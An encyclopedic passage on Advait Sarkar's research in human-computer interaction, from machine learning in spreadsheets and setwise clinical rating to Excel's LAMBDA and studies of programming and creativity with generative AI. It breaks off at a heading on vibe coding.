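# Advait Sarkar: researcher in human-computer interaction at Cambridge and Microsoft

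## Cambridge education and doctoral work on machine learning in spreadsheets, 2012–2016

Advait Sarkar is a computer scientist who works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design software around them. He is a researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, an affiliated lecturer at the University of Cambridge and an honorary lecturer at University College London. On his home page, Sarkar says he studies the design of human interfaces for artificial intelligence and ways of helping people to program and work with data. His doctoral research on machine learning in spreadsheets combined these two subjects.

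An accountant who types the formula =B2*1.2 into a spreadsheet cell has written a small program. It turns an input into a result that other formulas can use, and the spreadsheet runs it again whenever B2 changes. Researchers call this end-user programming, which means programming by people who do not do it for a living. In *Visual Analytics as End-User Programming*, Sarkar, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) applied the term to much of data analysis, from database queries to charts. They wrote that an analyst building a statistical model usually keeps the data in one file, writes the program in another and reads the output as text in a command window, and must understand all three to follow what is going on. A spreadsheet keeps data, formulas and results in one grid, and the research was meant to let people build statistical models there too.

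In machine learning, software derives a rule, called a model, from examples. In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly supplies examples, inspects the results and corrects them. An early system, Crayons, which Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen published in 2003, let a user paint over part of an image, such as a hand, and built a classifier that separated hands from background. Sarkar wanted people to be able to work the same way with ordinary tables of data.

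Sarkar took all three of his degrees at Cambridge. His *Publications & related shenanigans* lists an undergraduate dissertation from 2012 on inductive logic programming, a technique for deriving logical rules from examples. It also lists a 2013 master's thesis analysing data from bicycle-sharing schemes and his 2016 doctoral thesis. His main co-authors on the doctoral work were Alan Blackwell and Mateja Jamnik of the university's Computer Laboratory and Martin Spott of BT Research and Technology, the research arm of the British telecommunications company. BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, jointly sponsored his studentship, and the Computer Laboratory added a studentship of its own. Workshop slides by Blackwell and Sarkar (2013), *Usability Issues in mixed initiative visual analytics*, had already set out some of the questions. They covered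 the user's mental model of "mixed initiative" software, where the user and the software both take steps in the analysis, and the user's sense of control over it.

### Teaching a spreadsheet by example

The first system from this work, Teach and Try, consisted of a grid and two buttons. In *Teach and Try* (2014), Sarkar, Blackwell and colleagues explain it with the example of a maths teacher grading an exam. Each row represents a student, with the score in one column and the grade in the next. A score of 75 or above gets an A, 50 to 74 a B, and 49 or below a C. The teacher has graded some of the students and left the rest blank.

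The teacher selects the graded rows and clicks "Teach". The software adds them to its training data and marks them in green with a tick. The teacher then selects the blank cells in the grade column and clicks "Try". From this selection, the software infers that it should predict the grade column using the other columns. It trains a model on the taught rows and writes the predicted grades into the blank cells. In this example the model is a decision tree, a sequence of tests such as whether the score exceeds some threshold.

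If the selected cells already contain values, the software colours them without changing the values. A grade that matches the model's prediction turns green, and a mismatch turns red. For numerical columns, the shade depends on the percentage error. A teacher could use this to check a new colleague's marking.

The software has to infer the grade boundaries from the taught rows, which limit its accuracy. For example, if the highest C among those rows is a score of 44 and the lowest B is 55, the boundary could fall anywhere between them, and a student with 52 may get the wrong grade. The prototype also needed a table with one case per row and one variable per column, and many working spreadsheets are not laid out that way.

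To test whether people could understand this, Sarkar and colleagues adapted champagne prototyping, in which a researcher demonstrates an advanced feature to an ordinary user and then asks questions to check whether the user understood the idea without help. They added tasks for the user to do. The 21 participants were largely administrative staff at the Computer Laboratory and BT Research. Eight had some earlier exposure to statistical concepts, while the other 13 had none but knew the basics of spreadsheets. Three of the seven tasks involved filling in missing values, three involved checking existing ones, and one combined both. The experimenter demonstrated one filling task and one checking task, and the participant did the rest.

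Task times did not differ significantly between the 13 novices and the other eight participants, and the researchers took this to suggest that the software was equally usable by both groups. The result does not establish that, because the test could have missed a sizeable difference when the groups were so small and the times so scattered that a few slow attempts dominated the average. To show that the groups performed equally, the researchers would have had to decide how large a gap would matter and then rule it out, which they did not do.

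The researchers found that people completed their second task of a given type faster than their first, by a median of 2.9 seconds (p < 0.004). The mean gain was 33.6 seconds, but they discounted it because outliers had inflated it. They interpreted the speed-up as evidence that the technique is easy to learn, though some of it would probably appear with any pair of unfamiliar buttons.

What the novices said about the software is more informative. Asked how the computer might be doing this, some guessed at equations or correlations, some at hidden spreadsheet formulas or database queries, and some said simply that it "spotted patterns". On three occasions participants described something close to reasoning from precedent, which led the researchers to suggest that methods based on matching similar cases may be among the most intuitive. Asked why the computer might make mistakes, participants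 gave reasons that a statistician would recognise:

| Reason for error | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | 7 |
| Wrong or contradictory examples | 7 |
| Categories that overlap | 4 |
| Exceptional cases | 3 |
| An unsuitable method | 3 |
| Relevant factors missing from the data | 3 |

These are sensible answers from people with no statistical training. The researchers concluded that using the system had given participants some understanding of statistical modelling. But they asked the questions only after the tasks, so it is unclear how much of this the participants knew, or would have guessed, beforehand.

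The "Try" step caused more trouble than "Teach". Three participants selected whole rows, as they had just done for teaching. Two selected everything except the column they wanted to predict, intending the computer to try to use this data. The labels also confused some people, because "Teach" describes the user's action and "Try" describes the computer's.

### Showing the user what the model has learned

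Teach and Try relied on users knowing which rows to teach, which is reasonable for a small gradebook but not for a large, noisy dataset. In *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets*, Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues (2015) presented a second system, BrainCel, designed to help users choose examples and judge the resulting model. They wrote that users should be able to evaluate a model's quality and outputs critically, a concern Sarkar returned to a decade later with generative AI.

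BrainCel kept the two-step interface, with buttons now labelled "Learn" and "Guess", but used a single algorithm, k-nearest neighbours. To fill an empty cell, it finds the k taught rows most similar to that cell's row. It then uses the most common value among those neighbours if the column holds categories, or their average if it holds numbers.

In an example with invented numbers, k is 3 and the task is to name the species of an iris whose petal is 45 mm long and 15 mm wide. Straight-line distance, √((difference in length)² + (difference in width)²), measures similarity.

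| Taught flower | Petal length, width (mm) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Versicolor | 45, 13 | 2 |
| Versicolor | 48, 19 | 5 |
| Virginica | 51, 23 | 10 |
| Setosa | 14, 2 | 33.6 |

Two of the three nearest flowers are versicolor, so the software fills in versicolor, and the setosa does not affect the result. If the missing value were a number, such as sepal length, and the three neighbours measured 57, 60 and 69 mm, the software would fill in their mean, 62 mm.

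BrainCel also coloured each row by the model's confidence, which it defined as the mean distance to the k neighbours. For the flower above, that is (2 + 5 + 10) / 3, or about 5.7. A small mean distance counts as high confidence and makes the row green, while a large one makes it red. Red rows are therefore outliers or parts of the spreadsheet that the taught examples do not cover, and a user might look there for something new to teach. Because the measure depends on how near the neighbours are and not on whether they agree, a green row is similar to the taught examples but not necessarily likely to be labelled correctly. The flower would have the same colour if the vote had been unanimous.

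Other displays dealt with gaps in the training data. Bar charts compared the values in the taught rows with those in the whole spreadsheet, so that a user could see, for instance, that one species was underrepresented. A line graph showed the overall difference as a single number, the "discrepancy", which the software updated each time the user changed the training set. The discrepancy was the sum, over the columns, of the Hellinger distance between the taught and the overall distributions. For two sets of proportions p and q, this distance is √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), which is 0 when they match and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the spreadsheet holds three species in equal numbers and the user has taught only two of them, also in equal numbers, the distance for the species column is about 0.43. A network diagram drew each row as a dot with lines to its nearest taught neighbours, so that a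 user could see which rows a prediction came from.

Sarkar and colleagues tested BrainCel with seven people from humanities departments at Cambridge, excluding anyone who knew statistics or machine learning. Each participant filled in missing values in two standard datasets while thinking aloud, first with a plain version, in effect Teach and Try, and then with all the displays. All seven completed both tasks correctly in under 45 minutes. The researchers then counted five kinds of obstacle in the transcripts. With the displays, participants had less trouble finding the right tool and making tools work together, but more trouble deciding on a goal, using a tool they had found and understanding surprising results.

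The researchers drew no statistical conclusions because seven people were too few. Everyone also used the plain version first, so practice alone could explain some of the change. The researchers argued that the added obstacles were a good sign, because people had moved on to harder questions. One participant who, when using the plain version, had asked why a row was wrong later asked why the model lacked confidence in an answer it had got right, which is a better question and involves the definition of confidence above. But if fewer obstacles and more advanced obstacles both count as help, the counts cannot show whether the displays worked, and the case for them depends on the quality of the participants' remarks. Participants overwhelmingly preferred adding examples to removing them, even though a bad example can cause a bad prediction. This may matter to anyone designing such a tool.

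Sarkar and colleagues designed a companion system, Gatherminer, for analysing large collections of time series visually, and Sarkar applied his work in this area to patterns of faults in BT's network. Gatherminer displays each series as a row of coloured cells and reorders the rows so that similar ones lie together. It measures the distance between two series a and b as Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − bⱼ| · e^(−|i−j|), which compares every point in one with every point in the other but gives less weight to points further apart in time. Two series that peak one step apart therefore count as more similar than two that peak ten steps apart. In the reordered display, unusual groups appear as blobs and streaks. The user draws a box around one, and the software trains a decision tree to find which attributes, such as a region of the country, distinguish the boxed data from the rest.

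### Ordering patients instead of scoring them

All these systems depend on people supplying good examples, but in the ASSESS MS project, experts could not do so consistently. The project, with Microsoft Research, the drug company Novartis and hospitals in Switzerland and the Netherlands, aimed to measure movement in patients with multiple sclerosis from video. To train its model, it needed neurologists to label recordings by severity. Clinicians normally score symptoms such as tremor on a scale, usually from 0 to 4. Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (2016) report in *Setwise Comparison* that four clinicians agreed on scores for 100 videos and later scored some of them again. They took a median of 3.3 seconds per video, but matched the agreed scores only 23 to 69 per cent of the time.

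People tend to be better at judging which of two things is greater than at assigning a number to either. The team therefore showed neurologists two videos at a time and asked which patient was more disabled. Agreement improved greatly, but n videos make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 1,225 pairs for 50 videos and 44,850 for 300, and the team estimated that comparing all 44,850 would take more than 37 hours of continuous work.

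Setwise comparison still relies on relative judgements but needs fewer of them. On a touchscreen system called SorTable, a neurologist drags eight videos into order of severity and stacks any that look the same. Each set shares some videos with others (three in the final design). TrueSkill, an algorithm devised to rank computer game players, then combines the sets, treating each as a game among eight players and a stack as a draw. Every video starts with the same estimated score and a wide margin of uncertainty, and the algorithm revises both after each game. If A ranks above B in one set and B above C in another, it can infer that A probably ranks above C, although nobody has compared them.

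Eight neurologists from outside the project rated the same 40 videos of patients stretching out an arm and then touching their nose. They used both methods, at least three days apart, and the researchers varied which came first so that practice would not favour either. *Setwise comparison* (Steinheimer, Dorn and colleagues, 2019) described the study for a medical audience and added a check against two clinical measures: the standard score for tremor and coordination, and a timed test of placing pegs in holes.

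| | Pairwise | Setwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all raters (intraclass correlation, 1 = perfect) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Mean time for 40 videos | 77.9 min | 23.8 min |
| Correlation with tremor and coordination score | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with peg test | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Sarkar and colleagues had expected to trade some consistency for speed and were surprised to gain both. Neurologists agreed with one another more when they sorted sets, but their rankings matched clinical measures of the patients' condition no more closely than before. Sorting sets is still useful for training a model, since inconsistent labels make a model less accurate and expert time is expensive.

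The neurologists reported no significant difference in mental workload between the methods, although the researchers acknowledged that a larger sample might have shown one. All eight neurologists worked at the same hospital, because its rules required the videos to stay on site, and they judged only one movement. The researchers projected from those 40 videos that 400 would take about 3.5 hours, compared with 100 hours for pairs. In a statement for a 2017 student award from the Cambridge Society for the Application of Research (CSAR), Sarkar said that Novartis was actively using the system.

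### The thesis and its theory of design

Sarkar's doctoral thesis is titled *Interactive analytical modelling*. The Computer Laboratory issued it as a technical report in 2018, but Sarkar asks readers to cite it as a work of 2016. Its third chapter develops an idea he sketched in a 2015 paper on "metamodels". The BrainCel paper refers to that earlier paper when it suggests explaining other algorithms as though they were k-nearest neighbours.

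In March 2018 Sarkar presented the thesis's theory of AI design to a general audience in a TEDx Cambridge University talk, "Artificial intelligence: let's lose the hype and think practically". He summarises it in three steps: programming is about specifying behaviour; AI is like programming, except for two key differences that make it a black box (a system whose workings the user cannot see); and certain design principles solve the black box problem.

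Teach and Try fits the first two steps well. Users specify behaviour both when they mark rows as correct and when they write a formula, but they can't read the trained model afterwards as they can the formula. The third step is the ambitious one. BrainCel is the best evidence for it in the doctoral work, but it is a favourable case. A k-nearest-neighbour model computes its answer from particular rows, so a drawing of those rows accurately shows how it got there. A neural network doesn't work this way, and explaining it as if it did would give the user a readable explanation that could be wrong.

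## Spreadsheet research at Microsoft and teaching at Cambridge, to 2022

Teach and Try and BrainCel added machine learning to the spreadsheet but did not change its formulas. As a researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, Sarkar turned to the formulas themselves and how people write, check, reuse and understand them. He had earlier been an intern at Microsoft, where he says he worked on a project that became PowerPoint's "reuse slides" feature. He is a co-inventor on several patents related to the feature. By 2018, according to his own publications list, he was supervising interns at Microsoft Research.

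### The Calc Intelligence group

Sarkar's spreadsheet research at Microsoft is part of the work of Calc Intelligence, a group in the Cambridge laboratory that works closely with the Excel product team. In a history of its work on Excel, Microsoft Research traces the collaboration to 2013, when researchers and Excel managers collected ideas for the program in a spreadsheet and highlighted the most promising in yellow. This became "Project Yellow". In 2018, the Cambridge researchers formally established Calc Intelligence to "bring intelligence to end-user programming", especially spreadsheets.

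Andrew Gordon, a specialist in programming languages, leads the group, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Andy Gordon* (2023). Another member, Simon Peyton Jones, had been thinking about Excel since at least 2003, when he, Alan Blackwell and Margaret Burnett proposed that people should be able to define new spreadsheet functions on an ordinary worksheet. Other colleagues included Jack Williams and Neil Toronto. The group combined research on programming languages, machine learning and human-computer interaction.

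In January 2021, Gordon and Peyton Jones described two old weaknesses of Excel as a programming language in an article for Microsoft Research. Its formulas essentially handled only single values, such as a number or a piece of text, and users could not define their own functions without switching to another language such as Visual Basic. To reuse a calculation, they therefore had to copy it wherever it was needed, and correct every copy if it turned out to be wrong.

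### Calculation View

A spreadsheet column of 1,000 results looks the same on the grid whether it holds one formula copied 1,000 times or 999 copies and a number typed over the last one. *Calculation View* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) keeps the grid unchanged and adds a pane beside it that lists the formulas as text. An edit in either place immediately updates the other.

Suppose cells A1 to A10 contain numbers and the user wants their square roots in column B. In ordinary Excel, the user types `=SQRT(A1)` into B1 and drags it down to B10, and Excel adjusts the reference in each row, to A2, A3 and so on. In Calculation View, a single line does the same job:

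`B1:B10 = SQRT(A1)`

To cover 20 rows, the user changes B10 to B20. A similar line, `TaxRate A1 = 0.01`, puts 0.01 in cell A1 and names the cell TaxRate, so that later formulas can use the name instead of A1.

The pane also has to handle spreadsheets that people built in the usual way. The software first rewrites each formula in terms of relative position. `=SQRT(A1)` in B1 and `=SQRT(A2)` in B2 both mean "the square root of the cell to the left", so the software groups them. It then starts from the top-left cell of each group, extends a rectangle to the right and then downwards as far as the group allows, and lists that rectangle as one line. If somebody has typed a number over the formula in B6, the rectangle stops at B5 and a new one begins at B7, so the user sees two lines where there should be one.

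To test the design, Sarkar and colleagues recruited 22 people from four organisations, 18 of whom used spreadsheets regularly at work. After a ten-minute tutorial, each person did four tasks with Calculation View and four matched tasks in Excel without it. Half started with Calculation View. In the authoring tasks, they wrote one to three simple formulas and copied them across a range. In the debugging tasks, they looked for ranges that were too long or too short and for formulas overwritten with a number.

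| Median speed-up with Calculation View | All 22 | 11 less expert users | 11 more expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | 37.1% | 55.3% | 13.5% |
| Debugging | 40.7% | 44.3% | 36.7% |

The overall differences, a median of 54 seconds for authoring and 20 for debugging, were statistically significant. Participants also reported a slightly lower mental workload, by 2.25 points on a 21-point scale, but their confidence with spreadsheets did not change significantly. Sarkar and colleagues suggested that experts gained less in authoring because they already had ways of coping with long drags, such as zooming out or selecting cells with the keyboard.

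These gains are large for such a short introduction, but every task involved copied formulas, where the notation helps most. Participants also knew which two kinds of error to look for, and the researchers measured how long people took but not how many errors they missed. A wrong formula copied correctly to every row would still appear as one tidy line.

### Functions that stretch

Calculation View made a repeated formula easier to see and change. The group's second design, elastic sheet-defined functions, was meant to let people define a whole calculation once and call it by name, as they do with SUM. It built on the 2003 proposal, in which the user marks some cells of a worksheet as inputs and one as the output. When a formula calls the function, the software makes a temporary copy of the worksheet, puts the new values in the input cells, calculates the output and discards the copy.

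A function made this way works only for inputs of the original size. McCutchen, Borghouts and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic sheet-defined functions*, whose co-authors include Gordon, Peyton Jones and Sarkar, wanted the software to work out the general version. One of their examples adds sales tax to a list of prices:

| Cells | Contents | Values |
|---|---|---|
| F4:F6 | Prices (input) | 20, 30, 35 |
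| G2 | Tax rate (input) | 20% |
| G4:G6 | Price × tax rate | 4, 6, 7 |
| H4:H6 | Price + tax | 24, 36, 42 |
| H7 | Sum of H4:H6 (output) | 102 |

To use this with six prices, the software must determine which parts should grow. It divides the calculation into blocks of cells that share a formula and records which blocks each formula uses. Each tax cell uses the price in its own row, so the tax column must be as long as the price column. The same applies to the column of totals. The formulas all refer to one fixed cell for the tax rate, so the tax rate stays in a single cell. If n is the number of prices, F4:F6 becomes F4:F{3+n}, and the other two columns change in the same way. With n = 3 this is the original worksheet, and with n = 6 the prices run from F4 to F9. The column of totals would then extend over H7, which held the final sum, so the researchers also devised a way to prevent such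 overlaps.

An example can usually be generalised in several ways, and a program that guessed between them would sometimes guess wrong. McCutchen and colleagues defined what it means for one version to be more general than another. They proved that, under certain conditions, a single most general version exists and their algorithm finds it. McCutchen, Borghouts and colleagues (2018) set out these conditions in an earlier draft with the same title. The conditions exclude, for example, formulas that build a cell address from text while running, because the software cannot tell in advance which cells such a formula will need. If the algorithm recognises no pattern it can extend, the most general version may be the fixed-size function the user started with.

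The researchers then asked 20 people to write functions that process lists, using either elastic functions or the closest alternative, which stores a whole list in one cell and processes it with operations such as map and reduce. Map applies a calculation to every item in a list, and reduce combines the items into a single result. Participants found elastic functions significantly less demanding. This supports the idea of working from a concrete example, though it reflects how hard the work felt.

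Excel first took a different approach from functions defined on a worksheet. In their January 2021 article, Gordon and Peyton Jones expected it to gain MAP and REDUCE functions in the short term, and only hoped that worksheet-defined functions, elastic or otherwise, would come later.

### Reading other people's spreadsheets

Both designs help people who write formulas. *Spreadsheet Comprehension* (Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon, 2021) studied people who have to understand a spreadsheet somebody else wrote. The researchers watched 15 users work on real tasks, each with a file the user had recently received, usually from a colleague. One was checking projected returns on a property investment, and another was entering his household's expenses. Each worked for about 30 minutes while thinking aloud, and the researchers classified what was happening in each 20-second segment of the recordings.

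Participants spent about 60 per cent of their comprehension time reading what was in front of them and 40 per cent looking for other information they needed. The woman checking the property investment followed formulas to cells that contained more formulas, which she called a "rabbit hole", and sometimes lost her way back. Another participant switched between two sheets to find the rows where each category began and ended. He misread or misremembered some of the row numbers, wrote A168 instead of A167, and got inaccurate results without noticing. The man with the household expenses never found where to enter them because he did not know that an Excel file could have more than one sheet.

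Often the file didn't contain the information participants needed. They found yellow and red cells with no key to the colours, and columns of measurements with no units. In one case the author had put a critical explanation in the accompanying email. But every spreadsheet contained signs that its author had tried to make it readable, so Ragavan and colleagues put much of the blame on the software. People who write notes last tend to put them in the space to the right of the data or below it, and readers who start at the top left reach them last or miss them.

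Participants filled the gaps with guesses. Twelve of the 15 wanted to go back to the spreadsheet's author with questions, according to the paper's abstract and discussion, or ten according to its results section. Only three noted down what to ask, and all of them carried on working in the meantime. One woman voiced several assumptions about why her colleague had built a spreadsheet the way he did, but in an interview afterwards she mentioned only one that she needed to check.

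The percentages are rough because they come from 15 people doing 15 different tasks, and Ragavan and colleagues offered them only as a guide to further research. The direct observations are stronger evidence, because they show errors starting when someone misreads a spreadsheet, before any wrong formula appears. They also suggest a limit to Calculation View, whose list of formulas might have helped the woman in the rabbit hole but could not have shown why a cell was yellow.

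### How people met LAMBDA

In December 2020 Microsoft gave users of its Excel test version a new function, LAMBDA, that lets them define functions in the ordinary formula language. Gordon and Peyton Jones illustrated it with the longest side of a right-angled triangle:

`=LAMBDA(X, Y, SQRT(X*X + Y*Y))`

X and Y stand for the two inputs, and the last part is the calculation. The user saves the formula under a name, such as PYTHAGORAS, in Excel's list of names. After that, `=PYTHAGORAS(3,4)` gives 5 anywhere in the file. A LAMBDA function can also call itself, which makes it possible in principle to write any computation as an Excel formula. Gordon and Peyton Jones acknowledged that writing a LAMBDA function might take more skill, but argued that calling one takes none, so experts could write functions for their colleagues to use.

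Sarkar, Ragavan and colleagues collected 6,999 comments from YouTube, Reddit, Hacker News and Microsoft's forum to find out how users reacted. They excluded comments that were irrelevant or not in English and analysed the remaining 2,697 by theme in *End-user encounters with lambda abstraction in spreadsheets* (2022).

Commenters disagreed about whether LAMBDA would make spreadsheets easier to understand. Some expected shorter formulas and easier checking, since each calculation would be defined only once. Others feared that people would cram entire programs into a single cell, and a financial analyst predicted that the profession would not adopt a feature that made projections harder to audit. The analyst's objection points to a weakness in Gordon and Peyton Jones's argument, because a colleague can call a function without any skill but has to understand it to check the result. There was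 already a hint of this in the elastic functions study, where, as Sarkar and colleagues noted, participants had in many cases preferred to see a function's workings when they used it. The group had proposed another design, Gridlets, that reuses a calculation without hiding it, but had not yet tested it with users.

Some difficulties were more basic. One commenter thought "lambda" had something to do with wavelengths. Another discovered that the name chosen for an input was also the address of a distant cell (TAX1, for instance, is the first cell in column TAX). Many wanted professional programmers' tools, such as editors for long formulas, comments and version history. According to Microsoft Research's *Calc Intelligence*, the group released an add-in for creating, editing and reusing LAMBDA functions in February 2022.

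Commenters also discussed whether spreadsheet users are programmers. One liked LAMBDA because it let people build complex functions "without having to code". Another thought traditional spreadsheets let users remain "in denial that they are actually programming". Sarkar and colleagues found no consensus, and noted that someone can accept that writing formulas is programming and still not want to be called a programmer.

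Sarkar and his colleagues acknowledged that people who comment on a new Excel function are likely to be more enthusiastic than most users. The last comments date from a week before LAMBDA became generally available. The researchers were also studying a feature that Calc Intelligence had helped to create, although they quoted plenty of hostile reactions. The comments are good evidence of what early users hoped for and struggled with, but not of how many people use LAMBDA or whether it improves their spreadsheets. The researchers were cautious about predictions of a revolution, pointing out that in some collections as few as 7 per cent of spreadsheets contain any formulas.

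### Excel and Teams

Sarkar says that he "contributed (modestly)" to the design of these Excel features:

- dynamic arrays, which let one formula fill several neighbouring cells
- rich data types, which let a cell hold a record, such as the details of a company's shares
- LET, which names an intermediate result within a formula, and LAMBDA
- the navigation pane and the cards that help users fill in a function's arguments
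- Python in Excel
- Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant

Microsoft Research credits the Calc Intelligence team as a whole with helping to deliver dynamic arrays, data types, LET and LAMBDA, but the source for how much Sarkar contributed is his own account. The features he names do not include Calculation View or elastic functions, though his list of patents includes both designs under 2019.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sarkar also worked with Sean Rintel, Abigail Sellen and others on a diary study of Microsoft employees' remote meetings. He calls it the world's largest diary study of remote work during the pandemic. He says its findings contributed to Microsoft Teams, the company's meeting software, and gives as an example a 2021 paper on text chat during video meetings. He does not say which features changed.

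### Teaching and policy advice

Sarkar has also continued to teach at Cambridge. According to the university, he and Blackwell have taught a course called Interaction with Machine Learning to master's (MPhil) students in computer science since 2017. Sarkar says it was the first graduate course in the world to train students to build and evaluate user interfaces for machine learning systems. He now calls it Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence, while Blackwell lists it as Practical Research in Human-centred AI. Students design an original experiment and write it up as a report suitable for publication.

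Several of these reports have become papers. In one, Sian Gooding and Ekaterina Kochmar, with Sarkar and Blackwell (2019), applied the idea behind setwise comparison to language. They found that people label word difficulty more consistently when they compare words with one another than when they sort each one as "complex" or "simple".

Sarkar is an honorary lecturer at University College London, where he has given guest lectures to master's students in human-computer interaction. He says he advises the UK government, other national governments and regulators on technology, society, automation and data. The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy says in *Dr Advait Sarkar* that he works closely with policymakers on designing and regulating AI systems so that people keep their agency and remain accountable for decisions.

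## Studies of programming and creative work with generative AI, 2022–2026

Calculation View and LAMBDA were meant to make formulas easier for people to write and reuse. By 2022, large language models could write some of the code themselves. These neural networks learn to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and if that text includes code, they can turn a request in English into a short program. The best-known product was GitHub Copilot, which suggested code inside a programmer's editor, from the rest of a line to a whole function. It used Codex, an OpenAI model that solved on average 47 of the 164 problems in a standard programming test on the first attempt.

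In *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (2022), Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues compared programming with AI to older ways of programming. They drew on earlier studies and on programmers' accounts in blogs and on the discussion site Hacker News.

The most obvious comparison to prompting an AI for code is searching the web for code to reuse. Both start with a request in more or less plain English and return results that the programmer has to judge and often repair. But a search also turns up explanations and discussions, and often shows where the code came from. Copilot put code straight into the file, which was faster but left out this context.

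The model could also be seen as a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run, with the English prompt as the program. But programmers rarely need to check a compiler's output, whereas Copilot's users had to read the generated code and so had to know the language it was in. The same prompt could also produce different code each time, and there were no error messages to help users improve the prompt.

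Prompting can also be compared to using a specification language, in which the programmer states what a program must achieve and leaves open how. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had told Sarkar that he considered this different from compiling, because infinitely many programs can satisfy one specification. Prompts also leave many choices open, but their level of detail varies. A prompt can describe a whole application in a few sentences or spell out an algorithm step by step.

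GitHub advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer", after the practice in which one person types while another thinks ahead. Sarkar and colleagues considered this the weakest comparison. The human still had to check individual statements, and research on pair programming suggests that much of its benefit comes from having to explain decisions aloud, which Copilot did not require.

"What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?" (2022) concluded that programming with a language model was a distinct way of programming. Some of its reasons applied only to the tools of 2022. Coding agents, which carry out a task in many steps, now run the code they write and use the error messages to revise it. In late 2026, these agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

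The paper ended by discussing spreadsheets. In a study led by Ragavan, 20 data analysts had used GridBook, an experimental spreadsheet that turned English into formulas. They often had to rephrase a request several times, and they judged the answer mainly by looking at the result. The researchers suggested that an estate agent will ask for "the largest house" when the software needs a request for the maximum constructed area. People with no programming training might gain the most from these models, but they were also the least prepared to use them.

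### Learning what to ask for

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) addressed a problem they call abstraction matching. Users who know what they want still have to phrase it at a level of detail that the software can reliably turn into the right action. Older software often failed to interpret a request at all, but Codex would produce something for almost any request, which made it harder for users to learn which requests worked.

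Their solution was an Excel add-in that sent the user's request and table to Codex, ran the resulting Python program and put the answer in the spreadsheet. The add-in hid the program and showed the user an English description of it, worded so that they could edit it and send it back as a new request.

One example uses a table of astronauts, with the hours each has spent in space and a comma-separated list of their missions. The user types "calculate average mission length". A new column appears, but some of its cells are empty. In the two-step description, step 1 creates a column called "Mission Length", and step 2 fills it by dividing each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.

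STS is the label for space shuttle flights, so the program has counted only those. For an astronaut who never flew on the shuttle, it divides by zero and leaves the cell empty. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, STS-119 and ISS-31/32. His average should be 1,653.5 hours, but the program would divide by one and give 3,307. The user changes step 2 to count the commas and add one, which gives the right number of missions for everybody. The empty cells alone would have alerted the user to a problem, but not to the error in Acaba's figure.

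The descriptions came from fixed rules rather than the language model, so their wording was consistent. When the researchers sent unedited descriptions back to Codex, the new program it wrote gave the same output as the original about 85 per cent of the time, so a user who copied the recommended wording could sometimes get a different answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the add-in with 24 people. Half used it as described, and half used a version based on existing prompting advice, which asked them to break the task into steps, state the kind of result they expected and avoid relying on background knowledge. The tasks were to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculate the astronauts' averages and find houses that met three criteria. The researchers wrote the instructions in a roundabout way so that participants would have to find their own words.

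| Mean number of requests before the first solution | With descriptions | With prompting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl wins | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Astronauts | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Houses | 4.50 | 2.42 |

Everyone solved every task. The people with descriptions took about 33 minutes on average and the others about 28. None of the differences in time, requests, or ratings of workload and usability was statistically significant.

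The groups did differ in how they recovered from a bad answer. People who had descriptions more often recognised that an answer was partly right and went on to the next step (19 times versus 7). The others more often tried punctuation and keywords borrowed from programming (39 times versus 23). One participant with little programming experience said the descriptions helped to "shift my understanding of what it wants me to say".

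Liu and colleagues concluded that the descriptions improved people's understanding of what the model could do. They based this mainly on what participants said and how they reworded their requests, because the study did not test understanding separately. Fourteen of the 24 participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers and only three had little or no experience, so the study provides less evidence about the people who most needed help. The researchers expected the problem to outlast Codex, since people would use better models for harder and riskier work.

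### Creativity, convergence and "collaboration"

In a 2023 position paper, *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work*, Sarkar considered what users contribute when software writes the code or the report. He was responding to critics who saw the output of generative AI as plagiarism or a random collage of its training data. Using examples from literary criticism, art history and copyright law, he argued that creativity depends on how people made the work and on the community that receives it, and that no one can find it by examining the finished object.

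Sarkar suggested that AI shifts knowledge work from producing material to "critical integration". An analyst who used to write a whole report might now decide which parts to give to the AI, explain what each should do, and judge whether the draft is right and belongs in the report. This is a good description of some people's work, but it assumes that they judge the draft instead of pasting it in unread.

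Another risk is that work may become more alike if many people use the same few models, which Sarkar calls mechanised convergence. An essay-writing experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He partly supports this. Essays that people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback were more similar to one another than essays written without AI, though an untuned model had no such effect. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the participants' own sentences remained as varied as before. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of convergence in finished work than in how people think.

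In *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), Sarkar disputed the claim by promoters of generative AI that everyone was now a programmer because anyone could tell a computer what they wanted. He argued that AI has a homogenising effect on what people intend, and that working out what one wants is very difficult. Difficulties with the material can help people work this out, as when a writer discovers while drafting a paragraph that the argument does not work.

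In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), Sarkar objected to describing AI as a collaborator. Models depend on work by many people, including those who write or label the training data, often for low pay in poorer countries. He argued that calling the software a collaborator gives it credit for their labour and hides their working conditions. He proposed calling AI a tool or an instrument instead.

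The best reply is that "collaboration" can describe how people use the software without settling who deserves credit for it. A system that asks questions and proposes a plan behaves differently from a hammer, and designers need a word for that. Calling it a "tool" probably does not make the data workers any more visible either, since people seldom think about who made their tools. Sarkar himself later remarked that the collaboration metaphor can include a provocateur. None of this answers his complaint about pay and credit, which applies whatever people call the software.

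### Vibe coding

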